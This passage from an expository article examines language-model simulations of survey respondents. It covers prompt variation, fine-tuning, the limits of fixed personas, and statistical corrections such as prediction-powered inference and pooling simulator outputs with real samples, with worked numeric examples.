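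Jang and colleagues had more success by varying the prompt. They randomly changed the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona, which reduced the error on the Pew questions from 46 to 36 per cent. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans also followed the human gap more closely, with the correlation across questions rising from 0.57 to 0.68, an improvement that pure noise would not have produced.

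Varying the prompt can improve a group's distribution of answers, but it doesn't give the group's members lasting opinions. For individuals, the added variation is still noise. It appears when the same persona receives a differently arranged prompt, so it would fail the repeat-answer test.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen examples, here real people's answers. Ziaei trained the preference-tuned Tulu 3 model on 100,000 answers and tested it on six other questions. Exact matches rose from 49.7 to 57.9 per cent, but the ratio of standard deviations fell from 0.64 to 0.50, and for Nigeria it was only 0.11. Always giving each country's most common answer would have matched 63.2 per cent of answers with no spread at all, so the model moved towards that rule. A different training method that rewarded realistic distributions reduced spread even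 more, taking a smaller model's ratio from 0.73 to 0.21.

Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on participants' earlier answers. Fine-tuning raised the typical ratio of standard deviations from 0.63 to 0.93, but the share of variance the model explained through question-specific differences between people fell from 4.3 to 1.7 per cent. Adding enough pure noise to match the increase in spread would have multiplied the variance of the predictions by (0.93/0.63)², or about 2.2, and divided the explained share by the same number, leaving about 2 per cent, close to the observed figure. By this rough calculation, fine-tuning restored the amount of variation but hardly any of its connection to particular people.

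### Can a fixed persona respond to context?

Harry and Feng (2026) argue in *Personas Are Not People* that a fixed description of a person cannot reproduce how that particular person changes between situations. To isolate this change, they subtract the person's average and the situation's average from each response, then add back the overall average.

| | Text message from the city | Neighbour at the door | Average |
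|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Resident 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |

Resident 1's remainder for the text message is 2 − 5 − 4 + 5.5 = −1.5. Part of it may be typical of a kind of person, such as people who distrust officials. Harry and Feng call what is left Δ, the person-specific part, and prove that its covariance with a fixed persona's simulated remainder is zero under two assumptions:

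1. Given the person's type and demographics, the persona contains no information about Δ.
2. Given the same facts, the situation in which the person appears contains no information about Δ.

The proof also needs the persona and the situation to be independent once these facts and Δ are known. A simulated response depends only on the persona, the situation and random noise, so if none of these carries information about Δ, the response can't either, however large the model is. If the assumptions hold only approximately, the covariance may not be zero, but it has a small upper limit.

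The first assumption is plausible for a list of demographic traits but fails for some richer personas. For example, a fixed persona could state that Resident 1 ignores official messages but follows her neighbours, which is exactly the information that the assumption excludes. People's earlier answers predict their later ones well, which suggests that such information is often obtainable. The second assumption is safe when an experimenter assigns situations at random or everyone answers the same questions, but doubtful when people choose their own situations, as on social media.

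The obstacle is therefore missing information, and keeping the persona fixed matters less than the argument implies. Harry and Feng's alternative uses a rule to select an "identity state", such as parent or employee, for each situation. But the rule depends only on the person's stable attributes and the situation, so the same proof applies unless those attributes, or the set of states available to the person, carry information about Δ.

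Their experiments were inconclusive. Among 1,667 Reddit users, stable differences between people accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in personality scores computed from their posts, compared with 91 per cent with fixed personas and 29 per cent with the alternative. This supports the criticism that fixed personas behave too uniformly across situations. But the correlation with Δ was only 0.026 for fixed personas and 0.004 for the alternative, and the test could not reliably detect correlations below about 0.04. In a second test, on advertisements for a clinical trial, fixed personas matched the direction of five of six published effects, but matched none after the researchers added one sentence to the prompt. The alternative matched two, while guessing would match three on average.

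### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

None of these remedies removes the need for human data. Ziaei cites a study by Krsteski and colleagues that found biases of 24 to 86 per cent in estimates from simulated answers alone. The correction outlined earlier, which estimates a simulation's bias from people who have both real and simulated answers, is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023:

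estimate = average of N simulated answers + average of (real − simulated) over n surveyed people

Suppose 62 per cent of 10,000 simulated respondents support a plan. In a random sample of 200 real people, 50 per cent support it, but the model predicts 60 per cent for those same people. The model's prediction is 10 points too high for the sample, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 10 = 52 per cent. The corrected estimate is right on average over repeated samples, however biased the model is, as long as the surveyed people are a random sample and the researcher did not use their answers to adjust the model.

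Freedom from bias does not guarantee greater precision. If real and simulated yes-or-no answers correlate at 0.3, the standard error here is about 4.2 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 people alone. The differences between real and simulated answers vary more than the real answers do. A later version of the method solves this by giving the simulated answers a weight, in this case about 0.3:

50 + 0.3 × (62 − 60) = 50.6 per cent

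The standard error falls to 3.4 points, as if the researcher had surveyed 220 people. A simulator that returned the exact conditional mean would not need such a weight. Low variance within profiles helps for this purpose, and random draws that imitate the human spread only make the correction less precise.

Bang and colleagues approach the same problem by pricing a simulator in real respondents. For a question whose options have population shares θ₁, θ₂ and so on,

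r = V / G, where V = the sum of θ(1 − θ) over the options

G is the simulator's squared error summed over the answer options, and both V and G are averages over many questions. If the population splits 60/40, V is 0.48. A simulator that is typically 10 points off on each option has G = 0.02, so it is as accurate as a survey of 0.48/0.02 = 24 people. A researcher can pool it with a real survey by counting its prediction as 24 extra answers. If 55 per cent of 100 people support a plan and the simulator predicts 65 per cent, the pooled estimate is (100 × 55 + 24 × 65)/124, or 56.9 per cent, which is on average as accurate as a survey of 124 people.

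Pooling helps more in small surveys, and the weighted correction helps more in large ones. Pooling is equivalent to adding 24 respondents to a survey of any size, whereas the weighted correction with a correlation of 0.3 is equivalent to adding about 10 per cent, or 10 respondents to a survey of 100 and 100 to a survey of 1,000. Pooling also leaves some of the model's bias in the estimate and assumes that the new question resembles the old ones. That assumption is a serious risk, because the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best simulator's squared error.

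Across 961 questions from older surveys, each of the sixteen simulators was as informative as a sample of between 6 and 23 people. Combined, they would have matched a sample of 207 if their errors had been unrelated, but they matched only 25 because they mostly made the same mistakes. Adding human answers helped more than adding models. On weekly American polls, combining the best model with twelve others added the equivalent of 1.5 people, while putting the real results of three other questions in the best model's prompt added the equivalent of 7.

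Most of the improvement for subgroups mentioned earlier also came from using real results for the whole population. Bang and colleagues took the true overall result and added the model's predicted gap between the subgroup and everyone else. This made the best model's estimate as informative as data from 116 members of the subgroup, up from 27, because the model's errors for the two populations were similar and largely cancelled.

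Ecological inference also needed data on individuals to narrow the range of possibilities that census margins left open. With such data, prediction-powered inference can correct a covariance just as it corrects an average. Suppose two opinions, each measured in human standard deviations, have a covariance of 0.52 in a large simulation. Among 500 people who answered both questions, the covariance is 0.17 in their real answers and 0.50 in their simulated ones, so the corrected figure is 0.52 + (0.17 − 0.50) = 0.19. This correction requires the same people to answer both questions. A researcher who put each question to a different sample could correct both averages but, like Robinson with the census percentages, would still not know the correlation.
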